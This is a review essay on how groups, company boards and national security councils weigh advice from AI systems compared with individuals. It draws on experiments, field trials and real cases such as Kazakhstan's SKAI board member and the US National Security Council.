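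Timing alone cannot explain why groups relied on COMPAS more than individuals did. Both saw its prediction before judging the case, and early advice should have increased reliance in both. Timing could reverse the usual difference between groups and individuals only if it affected groups more strongly.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Taking more advice helps only if the advice is good. Groups can in principle check advice better than one person can, because their members may know different things and one may spot an error that the others miss. Groups showed no sign of this in the reoffending experiment, but the participants had no specialist knowledge and all saw the same file.

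In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) had 81 student teams, whose members knew different things, choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The attributes everybody knew made the best candidate look worse than the rest, and most of the evidence for that candidate was spread among the members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task, because a team can only find the best option by pooling what its members know.

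Some teams had no AI, while others could consult Alex, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. For some of the teams with AI, Alex had all the information about the candidates and recommended the best one. For others, it had only one member's share of the information and recommended one of the worse candidates. The teams knew that Alex had relevant information but not how much.

Among the teams whose discussions the researchers could analyse, 19 of 24 chose the candidate that the fully informed Alex recommended, but only 9 of 22 followed the partly informed Alex. Teams therefore followed right advice 38 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 8 points for the groups advised by COMPAS. Teams found the best candidate in 68% of cases with the fully informed Alex, 29% with the partly informed one and 28% without AI.

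Zercher and colleagues suggest that members of these teams distrusted Alex because they could not confirm some of what it reported. The partly informed Alex had taken the place of a third team member, and some of its facts were known to nobody else. Those facts were true and the team needed them, so the distrust does not show that the teams had detected the bad advice. Everything the fully informed Alex knew was also known to at least one member, so somebody could always confirm what it reported. Teams with the partly informed Alex questioned its output more, asked it for advice more often and discussed its unshared facts intensively, but they still tended to choose a candidate whom one of them had preferred before the discussion. All eight teams that found the best candidate had a member who had favored that candidate from the start.

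The teams in this experiment rejected wrong advice, but they also failed to use correct information. The comparison is also flawed, because the teams with the partly informed Alex had two human members and the others had three. The experiment did not test individuals, so it cannot show whether a person with the same facts would have trusted Alex more or less than the teams did.

In the quiz tournaments, teams often judged advice by whether the two agents agreed. Of the revisions whose reasons the researchers could identify, 54.8% were due to agreement between the agents, 35.0% to players' own knowledge, and only 2.2% to the agents' confidence scores. Teams were sensible to rely on the scores so rarely, because when the team and the agents disagreed, the scores were little better than chance at showing which agent was right.

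When both agents gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right. Teams that were wrong did worst when one agent repeated the team's mistake, failing to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time.

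Two agents built on the same or similar models may well share errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Yaniv and colleagues described the same problem with human advisers. Individuals also respond to agreement between AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from several AIs followed the majority less when the AIs disagreed, but this did not necessarily make them more accurate. The quiz results therefore give no reason to think that groups are especially prone to overvaluing such agreement.

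The quiz teams learned to choose between agents. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% of the time later, after watching the agents succeed and fail for several rounds. Feedback is more useful when advisers differ in ability. It had done little for the pairs in *Two to Tango*, where neither partner was reliably better, but the quiz agents ranged from 30% to 80% correct and had recognizable strengths.

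Teams that were better at answering questions were not better at using advice. The strongest teams tended to keep wrong answers, and some weak teams gave up correct answers too easily. Teams of average ability best balanced keeping correct answers with giving up wrong ones. This pattern is tentative because there were only nine teams.

### Child protection teams with a risk score

The studies so far used students, online workers and quiz players. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a field experiment with social workers who decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five, including a supervisor, met each weekday morning to go through new reports. They looked up the family's history, discussed the case, and all had to agree on whether to send an investigator. They sent one in about 30% of cases.

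The team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random. A statistical model had used past records to estimate the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, and the score reflected that estimate. Somebody usually looked up the score after the team heard the new report and before it decided. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

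Access to the score seems to have protected children. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that may indicate maltreatment into one index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, although the evidence for that result alone was weaker (p = 0.068). The number of investigations did not change, so the teams must have been better at choosing which families to visit. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and on 6% when it had not.

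The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They were hardly more likely to investigate cases with higher scores, whether or not they could see the scores. If Grimon and Mills had measured reliance as agreement with the algorithm, they would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

The social workers had good reasons not to follow the score mechanically. The model used the family's history but not the new report, which might describe a serious assault on a child with no history. Many children with high scores had also had a recent investigation, so another visit might add little. The social workers knew what went into the score and had been warned in training not to decide by it alone.

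Judging by the teams' notes, the score changed what they discussed. When it was available, teams more often wrote about siblings and custody (by 4.1 percentage points) and used words relating the current report to the family's past (by 4.3 points). The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams effort in piecing together the family's history and left them more time to consider the current report. They cannot rule out that it worked partly as a reminder to think about family history, regardless of the number shown.

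No social workers in the experiment decided alone, and the law required the county to use teams. Grimon and Mills suspect that group discussion contributed to the benefits. They compared larger and smaller teams but could not detect a difference in how much the score reduced harm. The experiment is good evidence that a group of professionals can benefit from an algorithm's advice, but it cannot show that a group benefits more than one person would.

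Help from an AI does not always improve a team's work. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for AI-assisted teams over unaided teams in assessing whether results in quantitative social science could be reproduced.

### Why the results conflict

The table sets these studies beside the earlier experiments with human advisers. Only the first three rows compare groups with individuals.

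| Task | When the advice arrived | Form of the answer | How the group agreed | Accuracy of the adviser | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge estimates, human adviser | After a joint estimate | A number | Joint estimate | Similar to the judge's | Took less advice |
| Reoffending | Before any judgment | Yes or no | Everyone chose the same answer | 57% | Agreed with the AI more |
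| Logic puzzles | After individual answers, and for some teams after a joint answer | One of four options | One answer per team | 68% | Were misled less |
| Quiz questions | After a joint answer | A word or name | Consensus | 59% for a random agent | Not tested |
| Choosing a pilot | During the discussion | One of four candidates | One choice per team | Right or wrong by design | Not tested |
| Child protection | After the team heard the report | Investigate or not | Unanimity | A risk score, with no recommendation | Not tested |

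All the groups had to produce a joint answer, so that requirement alone cannot explain whether groups take more advice or less. It also does not seem that groups resist advice from people but defer to machines, because a supposed chatbot misled the puzzle teams less often than it misled individuals. However, that evidence comes from only seven teams, and none of these studies gave groups the same advice under both a human and an AI label.

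The AI's accuracy does not obviously explain the conflict either. Groups relied more than individuals on COMPAS, which was barely better than chance, and were misled less than individuals by a chatbot that was right two thirds of the time and had started with nine correct answers. If groups simply responded more strongly than individuals to an adviser's quality, these results should have been reversed. But the systems cover a narrow range of quality. None comes close to the leading models of late 2026, and only the quiz agents and the fully informed Alex clearly had more knowledge than the groups they advised.

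Timing is harder to separate from the form of the answer. The pairs with human advisers gave a number after committing to an estimate, while the groups with COMPAS answered yes or no without having committed to anything. Two people who disagree about a number can choose one in between without needing an outsider to settle the matter, but a yes-or-no question allows no such compromise. Either difference, or both together, could make groups more receptive to advice.

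The puzzle experiment does not help much here because it differs from the reoffending experiment in several ways, any of which could have protected teams from the chatbot's errors. Its participants had already answered alone, could choose among four options, and could often prove that an answer was right. Four people are more likely than one to find a correct argument, which helps them reject wrong advice.

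One explanation that fits all three comparisons is that a group that cannot agree falls back on an answer it already has. A pair that has made a joint estimate would keep it, since both partners must agree to change it. As the previous section showed, this rule would produce about the same low weights on advice as those observed in pairs. The groups in the reoffending experiment had no joint answer to fall back on, but they had the program's prediction. The puzzle teams had their members' own answers and could often settle a disagreement by argument.

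This explanation is inferred from experiments that did not test it, and an explanation that fits three results is easy to find. The finding that more varied groups relied on COMPAS less is evidence against it. An experiment could test the explanation by giving individuals and groups the same advice from the same AI, either before or after they have settled on an answer. If the explanation is right, groups should take more of the early advice than individuals do and less of the late advice. If groups instead defer more to an AI regardless of when it gives advice, they should take more of both than individuals do.

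Such an experiment would need some conditions without advice, to separate the influence of advice from agreement that would have occurred anyway, and should use both numerical and yes-or-no questions. The timing experiments with teams used different tasks and algorithms from those with individuals, so their results cannot simply be combined to compare the two.

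## Boards and executive committees that consult AI

Some company boards already use AI advisers, though often for research rather than a second opinion. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* draws on conversations in 2024 with more than 50 chairs, vice chairs and committee heads from companies such as Nestlé and Shell. Very few of them had made AI part of their board work.

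The exceptions used AI at different stages. An Austrian chair had a language model simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. A Dutch chair gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet four conclusions that the board had already reached. Its assessment supported three, and the board went back to debating the fourth. A Finnish chair had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy retreat. Its recommendations matched the board's, and the board became more confident.

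The Dutch and Finnish cases resemble a judge-advisor experiment because both boards had committed themselves before they consulted the AI. In the Finnish case, the advice left the board's position unchanged but raised its confidence. Advice close to the judge's own estimate had the same effect in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues. Whether the board's extra confidence was justified depends on what information ChatGPT had. If it mainly had the retreat's notes, its agreement was weak evidence that the board was right.

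Surveys suggest that executives think highly of AI advice, but the figures need careful interpretation. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, cite a study by SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. SAP sells business software with AI features, so it has a commercial interest in this result. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives, without naming its sponsor, in which 94% believed that AI could give better counsel than at least one of their board members. A chief executive who thought poorly of only one director could agree with that. Neither survey measured how much people changed their opinions after hearing the advice.

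### Kazakhstan's voting AI

In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund of which it is the only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. It can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025).

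At its first meeting, SKAI mostly supplied figures. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) mentions a 75% rise in the fund's purchases from domestic producers, to 721 billion tenge over nine months, and a forecast that the year's purchases would greatly exceed the plan. These figures are useful, but the members did not have to choose between SKAI's opinion and their own.

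Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that SKAI attended six of seven meetings in 2025. The board held 21 meetings that year, 16 of them by absentee vote. Since only five were in person, SKAI must have taken part in at least one absentee vote. Research on how discussion makes groups more confident hardly applies to members who fill in separate ballots.

The attendance record does not show how SKAI voted or whether it changed anyone's mind. For most of SKAI's first three months, the board had six human members. If everyone voted and a simple majority decided, SKAI's vote could change the result only when the humans were split three to three, which is probably rare on a board chaired by the prime minister. SKAI would then break the tie, as COMPAS did for some groups in the reoffending experiment.

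SKAI could also influence board members through what it tells them before they vote, and whoever writes its prompts can shape that advice. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write the prompts and that outsiders would never learn how they had framed them.

The fund is extending its AI assistants to the companies it owns and hopes that AI will support as many as 70% of decisions in two years, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. This support could range from making a recommendation to searching old minutes. In September 2026, *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre*, an Al Jazeera report republished by the Dominican Republic Post, still described SKAI as a board member with voting rights. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) reports that on 1 December the government appointed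 a new head of the fund, and President Tokayev criticized ineffective boards of directors, bureaucracy and corruption. Tokayev was talking about the whole fund, so his criticism should not be read as a judgment of SKAI.

### Why most AI advisers cannot vote

Other organisations have given AI a smaller role. Mubadala, a state-owned investor in the United Arab Emirates, has built a system called Maia and pressed its portfolio companies to use it as a board observer, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. According to the same summary, Lloyds Banking Group is introducing a board adviser made by Board Intelligence. Bana and Julka describe the Lloyds system as a pilot, and as the first that a FTSE 100 company has officially brought into its board's work. International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, has an AI observer called Aiden Insight. It has no vote, but its contributions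 go into the minutes.

Most countries require directors to be natural persons, which is the main legal obstacle to giving an AI a vote on a board. Directors also owe the company duties of care and loyalty, which they cannot delegate. A board may use AI to analyse documents or make forecasts, but Bana and Julka explain that its members remain responsible for choosing the system, questioning its output and making the decision.

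Kazakhstan has such a rule too. Its joint-stock company law, in an unofficial translation on the state's legal database Adilet, allows only individuals to sit on a board and bars members from transferring their functions to others. When minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund pointed to a separate law that lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, replies that this law does not settle who is eligible to be elected. Ospanov also asks who would sign SKAI's absentee ballots, since having a person sign for it might count as a forbidden transfer of its functions. Ospanov suggests that investors consider asking for written promises of compensation in case a court overturns a decision that SKAI took part in.

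These rules keep most boards in the position of a judge with an adviser, and they may also affect how much weight the advice gets. Directors who must exercise independent judgment have a reason to show that they questioned the AI, which favors discounting its advice. They may also worry that a court could demand the AI's stored conversations and see that they ignored a warning, which favors following the advice. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

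### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders tested AI advice on about 300 managers and executives, who resemble board members more than the usual student participants do. As Çelebi (2025) describes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the participants saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without speaking to peers. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

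Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked with peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer group's proved more accurate. The researchers also treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, and these became more common after people used ChatGPT and less common after they talked with peers.

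The accuracy result depends on the price of a single share. If Nvidia had risen sharply instead, the same optimism could have made the ChatGPT users the more accurate group. There is separate evidence that the optimism was not an accident. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models overestimate how much recent price trends will continue and are too optimistic about returns. The executives' version of ChatGPT also had no live market data, which limits what the experiment can show about better-informed advisers.

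Counting decimals is a rough way to measure confidence, because a person can copy $132.50 from a chatbot without becoming more confident. This may be why the result differs from the experiments by Heath and Gonzalez and by Silver and colleagues, in which people who had talked with each other usually reported more confidence.

The larger problem for committees is that the experiment tested discussion and ChatGPT's advice separately, so no group received that advice and discussed it. A committee that consults an AI does both, and its members might pass on the AI's optimism, talk each other out of it, or grow more certain because the AI and their colleagues agree. Çelebi reports a recommendation to ask an AI for a first assessment and then have a team debate it, which may be sensible, but this experiment did not test it. The experiment also had no control participants who forecast twice without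 advice or discussion, so it cannot show how much people would have changed their minds on their own.

### Six human boards and one AI board

Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of Wharton compared boards of people with a board of chatbots. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes how six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents received the same business case and agenda. The researchers kept a transcript of the meetings, which lasted two hours for the human boards. Independent experts and AI assessors then judged every board under eight headings:

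- decision quality
- how easily the company could carry out the decisions
- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- depth of exploration
- performance of the chair

The AI board did better in almost every respect. Assessors thought the human boards went back and forth between options, made little use of the papers they were given and rarely set concrete targets. The AI board cited figures from the documents and reached clear decisions with next steps. It was weaker on the informal and interpersonal aspects of governance.

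The comparison has seven observations, six human boards and one AI board, however many people score the transcript. If all seven boards were equally good, the AI board would still have a one in seven (14%) chance of coming first. Winning under most of the eight headings adds less evidence than it might seem to, because a well-organised meeting tends to score well on several at once. The researchers would need to run many AI boards on many cases to learn how reliably AI boards win.

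The scores also measure how good a meeting looks to an assessor. Nobody carried out the decisions, so the experiment cannot show which would have made more money. Chatbots are good at citing documents and taking turns, which raises their scores on several criteria but may or may not lead to better choices. AI assessors may favor a style of argument like their own.

The human boards did not see the AI board's conclusions, so the study does not show whether they would have accepted them, even if the AI board reliably makes better decisions. But if the AI's decisions really are better, human boards lose more by ignoring them.

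Shekshnia suggests several ways a human board could use AI. It could summarize the board papers or work out alternatives when management proposes only one option. It could also coach the chair by pointing out that one director has spoken for too long or that the meeting has overlooked a good remark made a few minutes earlier. Such coaching might help with the problem Silver and colleagues identified, in which a team follows its most confident member even when someone else knows more. The most ambitious suggestion is an AI participant that can ask to speak at any time.

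Researchers tried AI in real executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian company. According to Bana and Julka, it led the executives to consider alternatives they might otherwise have missed. It helped mainly by interrupting habits of thought and slowing the discussion enough for people to reflect, and less through the answers it gave. This worked only if the executives actively questioned its output.

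This experience comes from one company, so it shows what can happen but is weaker evidence of what usually happens. It resembles the child protection trial, in which teams hardly followed the risk score but discussed cases differently when they had it. In both settings, measuring the weight of advice would have missed much of what the AI contributed.

### Power and confidence

Board members usually have power over other people, and there is good evidence that power makes people take less advice. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison, Rothman and Soll, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how much they took advice. In the second, participants completed an advice task and reported how powerful they felt. In the last two, the researchers manipulated participants'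 power. More powerful people took less advice in all four studies, and their greater confidence helped explain why. In the fourth study, the powerful participants' final judgments were also less accurate.

The lower weight that powerful people give to advice can do harm because they discount good advisers too. In four experiments, reported in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) found that participants with little or moderate power gave experts more weight than novices, while those who felt powerful discounted both. Confidence and a feeling of competition with the adviser accounted for this discounting. Powerful participants did give experts more weight than novices when the researchers led them to feel cooperative towards their advisers.

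All of these participants judged alone and had human advisers. A committee of powerful people might show both the effect of power and any effect of judging as a group, but adding the two together would be a guess, because both seem to involve confidence and so may overlap. Power may also affect the committee's discussion. If it makes people confident whether or not they are right, the most confident member, whom the committee may listen to, will often be the most powerful.

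It is also unclear whether executives would feel competitive towards an AI. An AI is not a candidate for the chief executive's job, and executives can take its advice in private without losing status. That might make powerful people more open to advice from an AI than from a colleague, which would fit SAP's survey and the way executives changed their judgements after consulting ChatGPT. But an AI that contradicts a chair in front of the whole board could provoke much the same reaction as a human rival.

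### A private adviser to the chief executive

The analysis so far assumes that the committee hears the advice. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a working paper revised in August 2026, Ferreira and Li (2025) ask what happens when the chief executive can consult an AI privately. They cite survey evidence that chief executives use AI more often than other executives do, which makes this case realistic.

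In the model, a chief executive who makes an effort finds a problem, such as a possible deal, whose difficulty *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chief executive's knowledge *z* is drawn from the same range, and nobody can observe either number. Without help, the chief executive assesses the problem correctly if *x* is no greater than *z*, which happens half the time.

As a tool, AI multiplies the chief executive's knowledge by a factor α of at least 1. It can also solve some problems by itself, and κ is the probability that it can solve one that the chief executive cannot. An AI that could solve half of all problems has a κ of only 0.25, because the problems that the chief executive cannot solve tend to be harder.

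From this set-up one can work out how often a problem defeats both the chief executive and the AI:

(1 − κ) / 2α

With no AI, the chief executive needs the board on 50% of problems. If α stays at 1, an AI that can solve half of all problems reduces this share to 37.5%, and one that can solve 90% reduces it to 9.5%.

In the model, a chief executive who asks the board for help risks being replaced, because directors take the request as a sign of low ability. A good AI lets the chief executive avoid that risk more often by not asking, so the board hears less. Ferreira and Li also cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people with access to an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, got them right less often and became much more confident. A chief executive who reacts the same way might see no need for advice even when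 the AI is wrong.

The owners in the model respond by choosing a friendlier board, one that sometimes keeps a chief executive when a better replacement is available. Asking for help is then less risky for the chief executive, which restores some of the lost information. The chief executive also becomes harder to remove, and pay falls because the job is safer. The company loses value when AI substitutes for the board's advice, and the chief executive is no better off. But the company gains when AI makes the chief executive more skilled, so the overall effect on its value could go either way.

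Giving the board its own AI offsets part of this. The AI would reverse the effect only if it improved directors' abilities considerably more than the chief executive's. These results are theoretical and depend on assumptions, such as that the board cannot see whether the chief executive has used AI. Ferreira and Li treat the board as a single decision-maker without internal conflicts, so their model cannot show whether a group resists advice more than an individual does.

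The model describes who hears the advice, whereas the experiments with pairs and groups measure how much weight people give to advice they have heard. The two can vary separately. A board might be willing to follow an AI's warnings but never hear them because the chief executive doesn't pass them on, or it might hear every warning and ignore it. Training directors to be more open to advice would help only in the second case.

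INSEAD Knowledge mentions a Swiss chair who puts board papers through ChatGPT before meetings to generate questions and options. If eight directors all consult the same model before a meeting, they may arrive with similar errors and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. By the formula for dependent opinions, even a correlation of 0.2 between their errors would make the eight equivalent to only 3.3 independent people. Each director may still be more accurate than before. If the board then asks the same AI for its opinion in the meeting, the directors would be right to change their views very little, because those views already include most of its advice.

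## National security councils and AI advice

The US National Security Council advises the president, who decides alone, whereas a company board decides jointly. The president chairs the council's full meetings, where cabinet members give assessments, raise objections and discuss risks. The president is then free to choose, according to Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped manage the council's work under Barack Obama. In the terms of a judge-advisor experiment, the president is a lone judge with several advisers, and an AI at the meeting would be another adviser.

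The results on pairs therefore don't apply directly to the full council. Studies of individuals who hear several opinions at once are more relevant, as are studies that found powerful people took less advice. Pairs are a better model for a cabinet whose ministers have to agree, or vote, before the country can use force, and for the committees below the full council, where officials do most of the work.

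### How committees shape what the president hears

*The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) describes four levels of the US National Security Council system that every administration since 1989 has used. Curlee was the council's acting senior director for intelligence programs until April 2025. At the lowest level, officials from the departments meet often and develop options. The Deputies Committee vets these options. The national security adviser, the White House official who runs the process, leads the Principals Committee, where cabinet members make decisions or recommendations. The highest level is the full council with the president.

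According to Adams-Smith, officials have traditionally tried to settle each question at the lowest level they can and have passed only the intractable ones upward. A committee is therefore the judge on many questions, and the president never hears the arguments. When a question does reach the president, the committee's joint judgment becomes advice.

An AI that advises a committee can lose most of its influence by the time the committee's advice reaches the president. Suppose a president wants to know how likely an adversary is to close a shipping route. The president thinks 40%, a committee has agreed on 50%, and an AI estimates 80%. If the committee moves 20% of the way towards the AI's estimate, its own rises to 56%. If the president then moves 30% of the way towards the committee's estimate, the result is 44.8%, compared with 43% if the committee had never consulted the AI. The AI's weight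 in the final estimate is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the president had instead consulted the AI directly and moved 30% of the way towards its estimate, the result would have been 52%.

These weights are only illustrative. If the president adopts the committee's estimate unchanged, the AI's advice keeps its full 20% weight in the president's estimate. An AI that helps officials draft the options before any department has taken a position might have even more influence, because the teams in the INSEAD experiments adopted early advice more readily.

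It also matters whether the committee sends up one recommendation or several options. Treverton, who served on the council's staff under Jimmy Carter, writes in *How the National Security Council typically functions to plan and fully assess risks* that the Deputies Committee usually presents a recommendation. According to Adams-Smith, the model that most people admire, that of George H. W. Bush's adviser Brent Scowcroft, gives the president several options. An agreed recommendation hides how far the departments disagreed. Like the combined estimates in the experiments by Bengelsdorf and colleagues, it may therefore persuade a president more than it should, particularly if the departments reached it by bargaining.

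Some options never reach the president. Curlee gives the example of a military operation that the Pentagon plans without the State Department, so the options paper omits diplomatic ways out. The president can't correct for that by weighing the listed options properly.

### Who decides in 2026

The Trump administration has cut the council's staff severely since January 2025, but published figures differ. Curlee counts fewer than 50 policy experts by June 2025, while Treverton puts the staff at around 150 after the May 2025 cuts. Ynetnews, summarizing a CNN investigation, reports a fall from about 200 to less than half that number. The figures probably differ partly because staff is defined in different ways. Adams-Smith notes that some administrations include the people who run the Situation Room, keep records or do administrative work, and others do not.

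The loss of regular meetings may matter more. According to Curlee, cabinet members still meet, but routine meetings of officials at the assistant secretary level never resumed. Adams-Smith writes that the full council rarely meets and that an informal circle of relatives, special envoys and business advisers now dominates policy. Marco Rubio belongs to that circle and is both secretary of state and national security adviser. He held the second post on an acting basis until Trump made the appointment permanent in September 2026 (Martinez, 2026, *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*). On 2 October, top cabinet members spent hours at Camp David discussing Iran and Yemen in an unannounced meeting that Axios called highly unusual, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Top National Security Aides Meet Secretly* (2026).

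Many of these accounts come from critics. Curlee lost the job in one round of dismissals, and CNN relied heavily on former officials. The White House told CNN that the council was more effective than ever and that the relevant departments had helped plan the Iran campaign. An official also told NOTUS that the president had chaired several council meetings and that experts routinely gave briefings. Two of the former officials CNN cited acknowledged that a smaller council can act faster in a crisis.

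Informal advice is not new either. Lyndon Johnson debated Vietnam over Tuesday lunches, at first with only the secretaries of state and defense. The critics say the change is that so little staff work now precedes the informal conversation.

It is unclear whether more advice would have changed the decision to attack Iran in February 2026. Some accounts suggest the analysis was missing. CNN's sources said the administration excluded military planners from prewar discussions, and Curlee argues that a working council would have examined what would follow if Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Other accounts suggest the president heard the warnings and overrode them. The New York Times' *How Trump Took the U.S. to War With Iran* (2026) describes the president weighing his instinct against the vice president's deep concerns and a pessimistic intelligence assessment. Just Security also attributes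 the failure to the president's decision-making rather than to the analysis.

If the analysis was missing, an AI could have quickly supplied some of it to a small staff, but if the president heard the warnings and overrode them, another warning from an AI might not have changed the decision. As with Janis's case studies of groupthink, hindsight makes it hard to judge how much weight the warnings deserved. An AI installed in the formal council would probably reach only some of the conversations that shape decisions.

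### Biases in foreign-policy groups

Scholars of international relations have asked whether groups correct individuals' errors in foreign policy. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that may make conflict more likely. The experiments compared individuals with hierarchical groups, which resemble a president with advisers, and with horizontal groups, which resemble a cabinet of equals.

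They tested three biases. Reactive devaluation means discounting a proposal because of who made it. Researchers can detect it by showing everyone the same peace plan and telling some people that their own side wrote it and others that the adversary did. The intentionality bias is a readiness to see another side's actions as deliberate. Risk seeking in the domain of losses is a willingness to gamble rather than accept a loss, as when a government escalates a war that is going badly.

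Groups were as susceptible as individuals to all three biases, and neither way of organizing the group significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction.

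This is compatible with the finding that pairs take less advice than individuals, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Groups can be as biased as individuals about the source of a proposal and still be more resistant to outside opinions in general. For example, an individual might give a suggestion a weight of 0.36 when it comes from an ally and 0.24 when it comes from an adversary, while a pair gives the same suggestion 0.24 and 0.16. The pair is less open to both sources, but attributing the suggestion to the adversary reduces its weight by a third in both cases.

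Of the three biases, reactive devaluation matters most for AI advice. Officials may judge a recommendation by which department, company or country built the AI system. The experiments give no reason to expect that discussion would remove this bias, though they did not involve AI advisers.

### How far advisers move presidents

Experiments with volunteers don't settle whether advisers influence real presidents. A president might appoint people who already agree with him, or listen to advisers and then do what he had planned anyway. A team of political scientists tested for influence using records of 2,685 meetings that US presidents held with their advisers between 1947 and 1988, of which 791 were formal National Security Council meetings and 1,894 were informal.

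The team wanted to know whether hawkish advisers, those more inclined to favor force, lead to more hawkish decisions. They estimated hawkishness from advisers' biographies, because judging advisers by what they said in the meetings would have been circular. Using surveys of the US foreign-policy elite, they trained a statistical model to predict hawkish views from traits such as party, military service and diplomatic experience, then applied it to all 1,134 people who spoke in the meetings.

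In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of presidents' contributions requested information, ideas or recommendations. Some debate occurred in 64% of the meetings, and 15% of advisers' contributions expressed disagreement with somebody. Advisers also argued in line with their backgrounds. In another sample, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflict or coercion than those at the 20th.

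The records contained 950 decisions about adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, such as a threat or the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. The researchers gave more weight to advisers who spoke more. In their statistical model, going from the most dovish set of advisers to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions in a meeting. They found no systematic link between the president's own hawkishness and these decisions, but with only eight presidents they could easily have missed one.

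The number triples only across the whole range of adviser hawkishness seen in four decades, and presidents rarely replace the most dovish advisers with the most hawkish. Because the model is multiplicative, a shift of a fifth of that range would raise the number by about 25%, which is still a considerable effect for advisers who lack the authority to decide.

The advisers were not assigned at random, so the pattern may arise because presidents already leaning towards force invite hawks, even if the hawks don't influence them. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing meetings within the same administration and controlling for the topics on the agenda. They also found that between 82% and 96% of the variation in hawkishness was among people serving the same president, so presidents did not simply surround themselves with people like themselves. These checks make it more plausible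 that advisers influenced presidents, but they cannot prove it.

The estimates are not weights of advice either, because nobody recorded what each president thought before the meeting. The researchers say they cannot separate advisers who changed a president's mind from advisers who influenced a president with no firm view. If presidents often start without a firm view, as the quiz teams did, an AI could have far more influence on them than the experiments with pairs suggest.

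### An AI adviser in an imagined Taiwan crisis

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that brought together technology and regional experts to work through a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan. The experts had a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

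The discussion suggested that such an assistant could slow down a decision as well as speed it up. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its recommendations with the views of the people around the table. The AI's advice was therefore one more opinion they had to assess before they could trust it. Officials would also have to check the additional material that AI produced, and fake videos could increase public pressure on them before they knew what was true.

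Chivvis and Kavanagh expected that the AI could either reduce groupthink or worsen it. It could challenge assumptions, criticize the preferred plan and point out alternatives the group had overlooked. But if officials thought it knew everything, they might converge on its view and stop listening to their own experts. One participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought that training and earlier experience with the system could determine which effect it had.

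They also expected AI to shift power between departments. An AI system reflects the assumptions of the people who build it, and the departments with the most money can build the best systems. If the Pentagon owned the leading system, the Pentagon's views might count for more in a crisis.

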